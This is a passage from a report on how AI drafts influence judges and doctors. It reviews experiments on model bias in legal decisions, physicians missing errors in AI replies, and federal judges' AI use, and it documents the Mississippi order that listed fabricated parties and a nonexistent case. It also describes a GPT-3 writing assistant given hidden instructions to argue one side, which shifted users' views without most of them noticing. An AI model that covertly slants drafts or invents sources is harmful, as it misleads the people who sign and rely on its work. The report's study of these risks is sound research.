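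| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The students and GPT-4o followed precedent and mostly ignored the defendant's character. The judges responded to the defendant's character and mostly ignored precedent. They even upheld the conviction more often when precedent supported reversing it, though with only 31 judges, that could be chance. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations, so asking a human drafter for reasons can also fail to reveal what influenced the draft.

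GPT-4o also upheld the conviction in 76 percent of runs when precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that it may be biased towards upholding decisions, perhaps because appeals courts usually do so in the texts it learned from. Such a bias would be hard to see in a single draft, but if 100 chambers used the model, many people could lose appeals they would otherwise have won.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good conduct only to dismiss it. In the version where precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, they told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should sometimes depart from formal rules for moral or practical reasons. It still upheld the conviction every time, and used the moral and practical considerations to defend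 the rule. A clerk can usually write an opinion that follows the judge's approach to law. If a model adopts the judge's vocabulary but reaches the same conclusions as before, the judge may wrongly think it follows that approach.

Newer models gave more mixed results. In 12 of 14 further tests, with different models and settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1. A few of the models did respond to sympathy. GPT-4o had also worked from summaries of the longest documents, which could have left out some details about the defendant.

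War crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car accident case from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a court has valued an injured passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, which the experiment's designers took to mean the law of the state where both people live.

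GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party, but the judges seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of the judges' "errors" under South Dakota's standard may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Discretion is a much weaker explanation under Wyoming's rule, which the judges also sometimes failed to follow.

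Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more closely makes a model a better judge. In *Judge AI* they argue that if GPT-4o were better than the judges, the students would have to be too, which they find implausible. This doesn't quite follow, because students could be better at applying a precedent to a file on a screen and still be much worse at running a trial or recognising a dishonest witness. Posner and Saran argue more persuasively that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be unjust, and that a court that never did so would lose something. Whether avoiding the damages cap is an example of this depends on one's view of the cap.

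### From the model's answer to the judge's signature

These experiments don't measure influence, because no judge read the model's answer before deciding. A model that decides differently from judges could change their decisions, but they may still reject its drafts.

In one version of the accident case, the crash happened in Nebraska, both people lived in Kansas, the passenger was the sympathetic party, and South Dakota's standard applied. Only 18 percent of the judges applied the cap, compared with 100 percent of GPT-5's runs. Suppose 100 judges, 18 of whom would apply the cap on their own, each receive a GPT-5 draft that applies it. The number of passengers who get the capped amount would be 18 if all the judges ignore the draft, 59 if half of those who would have refused the cap go along with it, and 100 if all the judges sign it. The experiment doesn't show where in this range judges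 would fall. Even the 18 percent is a rough figure, because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions of the case.

In two other versions, the judges and GPT-5 both followed the law every time. A GPT-5 draft would have changed nothing in those versions, even for judges who signed whatever they received. Measuring how much drafts influence the people who sign them requires trials in which people review drafts.

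The model's influence also depends on the judge's instructions. If a judge has already decided to apply Nebraska law and tells the model to write that opinion, the model's tendency to favor Kansas law won't affect the result. It could still affect the reasoning, which later courts may follow.

### Opinions that cost almost nothing to write

Re's 2024 forecast assumed that AI writing tools would keep improving and asked what would happen to judicial opinions. He started with Lord Justice Birss, an English appeals judge who had ChatGPT summarise an area of law and put the paragraph in a judgment. Birss already knew the answer and called the tool "jolly useful".

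Re expected opinions to become cheaper, more common, livelier and more varied, but less deliberative. A persuasive opinion now takes skill and time to write, so readers may treat it as some evidence that the decision is sound. That evidence disappears if anyone can produce an equally persuasive opinion for either side. Re thought readers might then stop reading the reasons and judge a decision by who made it, what trusted commentators say, and its consequences. Some courts might refuse to use AI for writing in order to preserve the authority that comes from authorship, much as people still admire chess grandmasters although computers play better.

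The loss of deliberation could affect the judge as well as the reader. A clerk who can't make the reasoning work may tell the judge, who will sometimes reconsider. A system that can write a plausible opinion for any result removes that warning.

Re's prediction that courts would find AI hard to resist looks right so far. An editor's note to McCormack's article reports that the Michigan Supreme Court began using Learned Hand, an AI product for courts, in 2025, and that Los Angeles County's trial court announced a partnership with it in 2026. Some judges object, including Kralik (2026) in *Keep humans on the bench*. The prediction that opinions would become more varied fits less well with the evidence on models' answers. Opinions could easily vary more in style while becoming more alike in substance.

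### A narrower job

Arbel and Hoffman argue for giving AI a smaller task than drafting the whole decision. Contracts often fail to say what happens if, for example, the price index they rely on disappears. A judge then has to supply the missing term, and scholars have long worried that judges follow their own preferences when they do.

Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59 percent, and the models reached 88 percent. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't just repeating standard terms. Tests on more than 100 other contracts also went well.

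The method works because the hidden term supplies a correct answer. This makes the result stronger than a test of whether an AI opinion sounds convincing, but it also limits where the result applies. There is no hidden term to check when deciding how much a worker should get for humiliation, and parties who never thought about a problem may not have had any shared intention to recover.

The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Their wrong guesses probably lean towards standard terms, so parties who bargained for something different would be harmed most. Lawyers did even worse on the unusual contracts, but a single model would repeat the same bias in every court that used it.

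Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that either side can contest. They also suggest that parties could name a model in the contract, before they know which side its answer would favour. When the prediction is evidence, the losing party sees it and can attack it by changing the prompt, trying another model, or showing that the deal was unusual. Parties never get to see and challenge a clerk's bench memo, or an AI draft that a judge reads privately and signs.

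## Do professionals correct AI drafts, or adopt them?

The judges in the car accident experiment decided without seeing GPT-5's answer. Other researchers have given professionals, mostly doctors, drafts or advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and recorded what the professionals then sent or decided.

### Editing replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained factual mistakes or omissions that could harm the patient.

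On average, the 20 doctors failed to fix two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one doctor addressed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without any edits. So in roughly another quarter of cases, the doctor edited the draft but left the error in, and a hospital that counted edits would have mistaken this for careful review.

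The doctors caught about a third of the errors, close to the 30 percent assumed in the thousand-file example. Ninety percent of them called the drafts trustworthy, and 75 percent called them safe. But the study was small, and no real patient was at risk. All the doctors worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which six radiation oncologists in Boston wrote their own replies to messages from fictional cancer patients, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160.

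Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. They found no clear difference between the drafts and the edited replies, while both differed sharply from what the oncologists wrote alone. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, and were less likely to include an instruction to come in or the doctor's next steps. In about 8 percent of the ratings, an oncologist judged that the draft could lead to severe harm or death if nobody corrected it, usually because it was wrong about how urgent the problem was.

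Some of this resemblance is probably harmless, since a busy doctor has little reason to delete three accurate paragraphs about skin care. But the oncologists also agreed with each other more when they edited AI drafts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. The advice a patient received had depended heavily on which doctor answered, but with a shared draft it depended less on the doctor and presumably more on the draft. Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors were adopting the AI's assessment of the patient instead of using the AI to express their own.

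A full test of whether the oncologists adopted the drafts' advice in place of their own would have required giving them a second set of drafts with different advice. Greater agreement is also good for patients if the draft is right. But these doctors had practised answering such messages unaided before they saw any drafts, and their edited replies still resembled the drafts.

More recent work suggests that the drafts' length is still a problem. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI-drafted replies in a patient portal. The study found that errors and unnecessary detail can leave doctors with more editing, which may cancel out the time the draft was meant to save.

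### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

A diagnosis has a clearer right answer than a reply to a worried patient, so experiments on diagnosis can measure the damage from a wrong suggestion more precisely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

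The doctors given faulty recommendations averaged 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If all of it came from the three cases with errors, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. The doctors given faulty recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, by 18 points after adjustment.

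This trial comes close to answering the replacement question. It randomly assigned doctors to a reliable or an unreliable adviser on the same cases, and the adviser's reliability affected many diagnoses. The trial is weaker evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and miss its errors. The comparison group received good advice on all six cases, so some of the gap may come from help the other doctors didn't get. Doctors with no AI might also have scored below 84.9 percent.

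In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by recording each doctor's own answer first. Forty-six doctors in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors could then keep or change their answers.

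Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Doctors who had been wrong switched to CORA's answer 64 percent of the time when it was right. When doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. In the other 17, about a third, they abandoned a correct answer they had just written down after seeing CORA's wrong one.

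The citations seem to have strongly affected whether doctors kept their own correct answers. The doctors rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer. Those who saw no support for a wrong answer kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the wrong answer did so in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so doctors may have been least sure of themselves on the questions with convincing citations. But a citation can do harm as well as good, because a plausible source makes a draft look as if somebody has already checked it.

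In the same study, CORA alone was right about 88 percent of the time on the 192 questions where three doctors rated the citations. A doctor who accepted every answer without thinking would probably have scored higher than the doctors who had CORA's help. When the drafter knows more than the signer, nominal sign-off can produce better results on average than conscientious review, though it leaves all the drafter's errors in place.

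*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other trials, whose results on accuracy and time are mixed. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

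### Counting the errors that get through

The apparent severity of automation bias depends partly on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. The study measures both automation bias and anchoring against each pathologist's independent estimate.

Suppose the true figure is 20 percent and the decision depends on whether it is above or below 25. A pathologist working alone estimates 20, but settles on 30 after seeing an AI estimate of 40. The move towards 40 is anchoring. It is also automation bias, because the pathologist followed the AI from a correct decision to a wrong one. Settling on 24 would have been anchoring without automation bias, and a study that counted only wrong decisions would have missed the anchoring.

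*Stuck on Suggestions* divides the number of automation bias cases by the number of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. A hospital can use this rate to judge how often the problem will affect patients. The rate is much less useful for judging how carefully pathologists check the AI's estimates, because it falls whenever the AI improves, even if they never check anything.

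The rate at which AI makes professionals less accurate can be low across all cases but much higher among the cases the AI gets wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 percent. The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, and in 12 of those, or 10 percent, the loss met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

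A tenth is still much better than the third in Chanda and colleagues' study, but the figures aren't quite comparable. Chanda and colleagues counted only cases that the doctor had got right alone. The 120 wrong predictions probably include some that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway, and leaving those out would raise the pathologists' figure. The pathologists were also looking at the tissue itself, whereas a doctor answering a written question has little to check the AI's answer against.

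### Reviewing debt cases

Anchoring also affects judges, and did so long before AI could draft text. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists studies of it going back to 2006. However, two 2026 trials of AI assistance in legal work had more encouraging results than Biro and colleagues' experiment with doctors.

Courts grant a default judgment to a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles trial court, where debt collectors file as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per request to check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

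These reviews often fail even when no AI is involved. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused 4 percent, reduced the award in 10 percent, and required corrections in 32 percent. They also sampled 92 requests before the court ruled on them. The court granted all 92, although six had defects that should have led it to refuse them. As in Harris County, one side had written the papers, but in these cases nobody argued against them.

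The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", gives a reason, and links to the exact lines in the file. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case.

The students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26 percent less time. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, while the students working alone caught 11. The difference was smaller for the 11 cases that the court should have refused outright, where students with the assistant caught 9 and those without it caught 8. But they caught only 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, one fewer than the students working alone.

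Much of the benefit came from students rejecting fewer valid cases, which saves creditors trouble but doesn't help defendants who don't owe the money.

Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students accepted some errors that unassisted students would have avoided. But the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed most of the errors.

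The task probably explains much of this. A student who reads that the last payment was on December 4, 2022 can click on the quotation and confirm it in seconds, much faster than finding the date unaided. A doctor reading a fluent reply to a patient has to notice that something is wrong before knowing what to look up. The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's own staff, and a checklist that required them to answer each question separately. Attorneys with four minutes per case might rely more on the assistant, though they would also know the work better.

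### Judges with a drafting assistant

The other legal trial took place in working courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The largest group received JudgeGPT and six training sessions on how to use it. JudgeGPT is an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. A smaller group received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the control group took only the course.

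Courts where more judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, with about a fifth of judges in that group, a district resolved about 1,850 more cases a year, or 6.3 percent more. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. The judges didn't report working longer hours.

Mehmood and colleagues also compared judges' written opinions from before and after the trial began, using a GPT model to pick the better opinion in each pair. It picked the later one about 59 percent of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted training, compared with 42 percent for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers also judged a sample of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just favoring prose polished by another language model.

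These results are impressive for a cheap tool, but they don't show who controlled the decisions. If JudgeGPT had moved a hundred wins from tenants to landlords, the appeal rate could have stayed flat, because a hundred tenants would have replaced a hundred landlords as the losers who might appeal. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those to take several years to appear. They also looked for bias in how opinions discussed women and religion and found little change, which makes a large slant on those subjects less likely.

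It's also unclear how many judges were approving AI drafts at all. The targeted training encouraged them to use JudgeGPT to improve their own text and summarise documents, and discouraged them from having it write whole passages. A judge who writes a ruling and asks for better grammar still has real authority over it. The control group also used AI, and by the end 55 percent of its judges described themselves as frequent users of generative AI.

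Neither legal trial measures whether an AI draft changed who won a real case. The students issued no judgments, and the Pakistani records don't show what each judge would have decided without JudgeGPT.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Most of the medical experiments used errors that a careful expert could spot. A draft can also favour one side without containing a false statement, and researchers have tested this by giving members of the public a biased writing assistant.

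Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others were split into two groups and had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

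Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any suggestion and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. People who finished quickly moved furthest towards the assistant's position, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

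Their opinions seem to have shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Few people noticed anything odd. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 30 percent of those whose views it contradicted and to only 10 percent of those whose views it supported.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They chose weightier subjects, including standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Again, people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position.

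Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't stop the suggestions from shifting their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading a ready-made argument did. The researchers attribute this to people producing the biased argument themselves, since expressing a view can make a person more inclined to hold it.

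If that explanation is right, editing a draft may sometimes increase the drafter's influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people respond to opinionated suggestions, describes writers who built the AI's framing into their own reasoning as they reworked its text in their own tone and drew on their own experience. A judge who rewrites every sentence of a slanted draft could end up more convinced by it than one who only reads it. This is speculative, since the study doesn't establish cause and effect and has no evidence from judges.

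Professionals are probably harder to sway than these participants were. Jakesch and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views, paid $1.50 for the task, and used a far more one-sided assistant than any court would buy. A judge who has heard two lawyers argue a case is better equipped to resist a slanted draft. But the participants do resemble an undecided judge, such as Judge Goodwin when he wrote to his clerk that he was at a crossroad.

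### Drafts that nobody uses

In all of these experiments, participants were shown AI text and asked to respond, but in ordinary work people can ignore it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 doctors, nurses and other staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used only 19.4 percent of the AI's draft replies. Use rose from 12 percent to 20 percent after the health system improved its instructions to the AI.

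Other hospitals have had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Yet reviewers often rated AI replies as good as clinicians' own or better, and many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. Measured time savings were inconsistent. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that research at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds a reply, not counting the effort of reviewing and editing drafts.

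Using fewer AI drafts limits the number of wrong replies sent. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies and 5 percent of them are wrong. If doctors use every draft and miss two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did, they send about 33 wrong replies. If they use 19.4 percent of the drafts, chosen without regard to quality, they send six or seven. If they are good at discarding bad drafts, they send fewer.

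But doctors may have left a draft unused because they never opened it, not because they judged it wrong. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. We also can't tell much from low use about how closely doctors checked the drafts they did send to patients.

Clinicians ignored the early drafts partly because they were long and often unhelpful, so better drafts will probably get more use. The simulations, in which doctors were expected to work through every draft, may then be a better guide to practice than the New York logs.

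### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree about how often a professional corrects a wrong AI suggestion, but they also set very different tasks.

| Task | Share of AI output that was wrong | Did reviewers answer first? | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors replying to patients | 22% of drafts | No | Doctors missed two-thirds of the errors |
| Doctors diagnosing six cases | 50% in the group with faulty advice | Not required | Average score across all six cases was 14 points lower |
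| Dermatology questions | About 12% | Yes | Doctors gave up 17 of 48 right answers |
| Lung pathology | 2% | No, but they also read cases without AI | Pathologists were harmed by 12 of 120 wrong predictions |
| Debt judgments | 2% to 13%, depending on the requirement | No | Students caught most of the errors |

The error rates matter because people may become suspicious of an AI system that is wrong half the time. The doctors in Pakistan had many chances to notice that the AI was unreliable, yet its faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. Someone who sees one bad draft in fifty has much less reason to be suspicious, so experiments with many planted errors could overstate how well people catch errors in practice. The pathologists are a counterexample, since they resisted most of the wrong predictions even though these were rare.

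Forming a view first gives a signer something to compare with the draft, but there is little evidence that this protects them from its errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors wrote down their answers first and still abandoned about a third of the correct ones when CORA disagreed. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors got the AI's opinion before forming their own and others got it after. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources. To learn how much the order matters when a draft is wrong, researchers would have to give both groups the same faulty draft.

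How easily a reviewer can check the output seems to matter more. The students could click through to a quotation, and the pathologists had the tissue in front of them. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study had to notice an omission in a fluent paragraph, and the participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study had no false statement to find. The worst results come from tasks like the last two, which are also the closest to signing a finished document.

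The simulations may have made participants either less or more careful than they would be at work. No patient or debtor could suffer from a mistake, but participants knew that researchers were watching them, and most had more time than a judge with forty motions due. The Pakistani courts are the most realistic setting, but Mehmood and colleagues couldn't plant errors in live cases, so they couldn't count how many the judges would have signed off on.

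## How much are AI drafts used, and what has happened when review failed?

Outside experiments, two US federal judges issued rulings in 2025 with errors that appeared after their staff used AI. The opposing lawyers noticed the errors in each case. How worrying this is depends partly on how often judges work from AI drafts, and the most direct evidence comes from asking judges.

### A survey of federal judges

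In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a short questionnaire to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, trial and appeals judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one daily or weekly. The most popular tools were the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database, followed by ChatGPT.

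Very few of the judges used AI to write rulings.

| Use of AI in the judge's own work | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

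The 1.8 percent who drafted filed documents with AI were two of the 110 judges who answered that question. Given sampling error alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.4 percent, or about four to about 110 federal judges nationwide.

The 390 judges who didn't reply are a bigger problem. Sixty-nine of the 502 judges sampled reported using AI. If none of the nonrespondents used it, the true share for the sample would be 14 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but it's hard to guess even the direction of the error. Judges who like AI may have been more likely to respond. But the survey went out about six weeks after the two judges' explanations became public, and one respondent wrote that publishing invented citations would be reason to seriously consider resigning. A judge who feels that way might not admit to using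 AI drafts, even in confidence.

Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, ticking "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting that they used some of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues chose not to define AI, and one judge asked whether text prediction counted.

Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeals courts, where scholars have studied clerks' drafting most closely. Jaitley and colleagues left out the Supreme Court, judges on senior status (a form of semi-retirement in which many still hear cases) and all state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary.

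### What judges know about their own chambers

A judge who never uses AI may still sign text that a clerk produced with it. For nearly every task, judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves. For legal research, they reported 39.8 percent for staff and 30.0 percent for themselves. But judges don't always know how their clerks work. One wrote "I don't know" when asked how the staff used AI, and another wasn't certain whether they used it at all. If a clerk has a chatbot write an order and presents it as their own work, the judge will truthfully report no AI drafting. The 1.8 percent therefore describes judges' own habits and could be far below the share of chambers in which some orders begin as AI text. Software that recognises AI writing could in principle count those orders without asking anyone.

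Chambers policies on AI vary widely. A third of judges permitted their staff to use it, including 7.4 percent who encouraged it. Another 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. These labels are imprecise. One judge who encouraged AI use firmly barred it from writing orders or opinions, while one who formally prohibited it let clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Many of the judges who commented likewise allowed research but forbade drafting.

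That line protects less than it seems to, because a clerk who relies on an AI summary of the law can pass on its mistakes even when she writes every word of the memo herself. One judge described a clerk who had finished a memo and, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. The clerk had her own memo to compare it with, which a clerk using AI to save time would not have.

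### Deciding first and drafting afterwards

Some judges say they use AI to draft rulings after deciding the case themselves. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes settles on his judgment and then has AI write the ruling. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also use AI to help draft orders, and all three said they don't rely on it to decide cases. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard in California uses AI for initial drafts of orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

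If these judges work as they describe, they keep real authority over who wins, but AI may have helped form the decision before the drafting began. Rodriguez has AI build a timeline of the case and sometimes asks it for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He told Wu that in a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for any statements that appear discriminatory. If the depositions contain six such statements and the tool finds five, a judge may decide the case without knowing about the sixth, even if he decides alone and asks for a draft only afterwards.

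Rodriguez says he does his own preparation and treats the tool as an extra set of eyes. His preparation would largely solve the problem by giving him another chance to find the missing statement. A judge who used the tool instead of reading the depositions wouldn't have that chance, but could describe the process in the same words.

It is very tempting to save the reading time. Rodriguez timed himself writing a 130-page set of findings of fact and conclusions of law the traditional way. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft findings from the public documents in the case. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI he could have produced a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

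This estimate comes from one judge in one case, and he already knew the evidence thoroughly when he read the AI draft. A judge who started from the draft would take longer to check it properly, or check it less well. AI drafting may also save the most time on the documents that are hardest to verify, such as long findings like those in Harris County. Rodriguez requires his staff to run AI-generated content through Westlaw or Lexis, another legal database. That check should catch a fake case but not a misdescribed witness.

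Courts are still at an early stage of using AI drafts. The company Learned Hand told Wu that trial courts in ten states use its product. Los Angeles is testing it in a one-year pilot limited to certain civil motions.

### The Mississippi restraining order

The best-documented failure began in June 2025, when teachers, students and others challenged a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law while the court considered a longer-lasting injunction.

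Much of what the order said about the case was false. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 people and organisations as plaintiffs who had never been parties, and two officials as defendants in roles in which they hadn't been sued. It attributed four phrases to the law that aren't in it, including "critical race theory". It also relied on declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who weren't in the record and may not exist.

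The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22. The next day the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, backdated to July 20. When the state asked the court to put the original back, Wingate refused. He called the mistakes clerical and, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, argued that correcting them didn't affect the substance of the ruling.

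The corrected order cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 federal appeals court decision, but Mississippi Today reporters searched for the case that July and couldn't find it. A law professor who studies AI errors in court was puzzled by the mistakes but hesitant to blame AI for them.

The cause became public only after Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks. This early draft skipped that review, he wrote, and should never have reached the docket. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said that by "clerical" he had meant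 a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

The excuse that someone posted the wrong file explains the first order better than the second. By July 23 the court knew the draft was unreliable, because the state had supplied a list of its mistakes. Looking up every case in the draft would then have shown that *Cousins* didn't exist. The chambers seems to have fixed the mistakes the state listed and trusted the rest. Posting the wrong file doesn't explain that review, which was weak even for a busy court.

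Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he sees it, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed the problem with *Cousins*, but a reader could find the imaginary plaintiffs and witnesses only by comparing the order with the case file. The second clerk might do that, although the procedure still leaves the checking to staff. A judge who had followed the case closely should have recognised at least some of the wrong parties.

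### Did the AI draft change the result?

Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction in August 2025, which blocked the law while the case continued. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, and asked for a new judge. At the argument a year later, a judge on the panel called the use of AI a serious matter. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that a judge also asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision.

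This is the replacement question applied to one order, and the evidence favours McDuff, though not conclusively. Wingate kept the restraining order in force after removing most of the false material, and he ruled for the same side again the following month. He would probably have ruled the same way in July with an accurate draft. But a judge may find it awkward to change course three days after publicly blocking a law, so keeping the order is weaker evidence than a fresh ruling from someone who had never seen the first draft.

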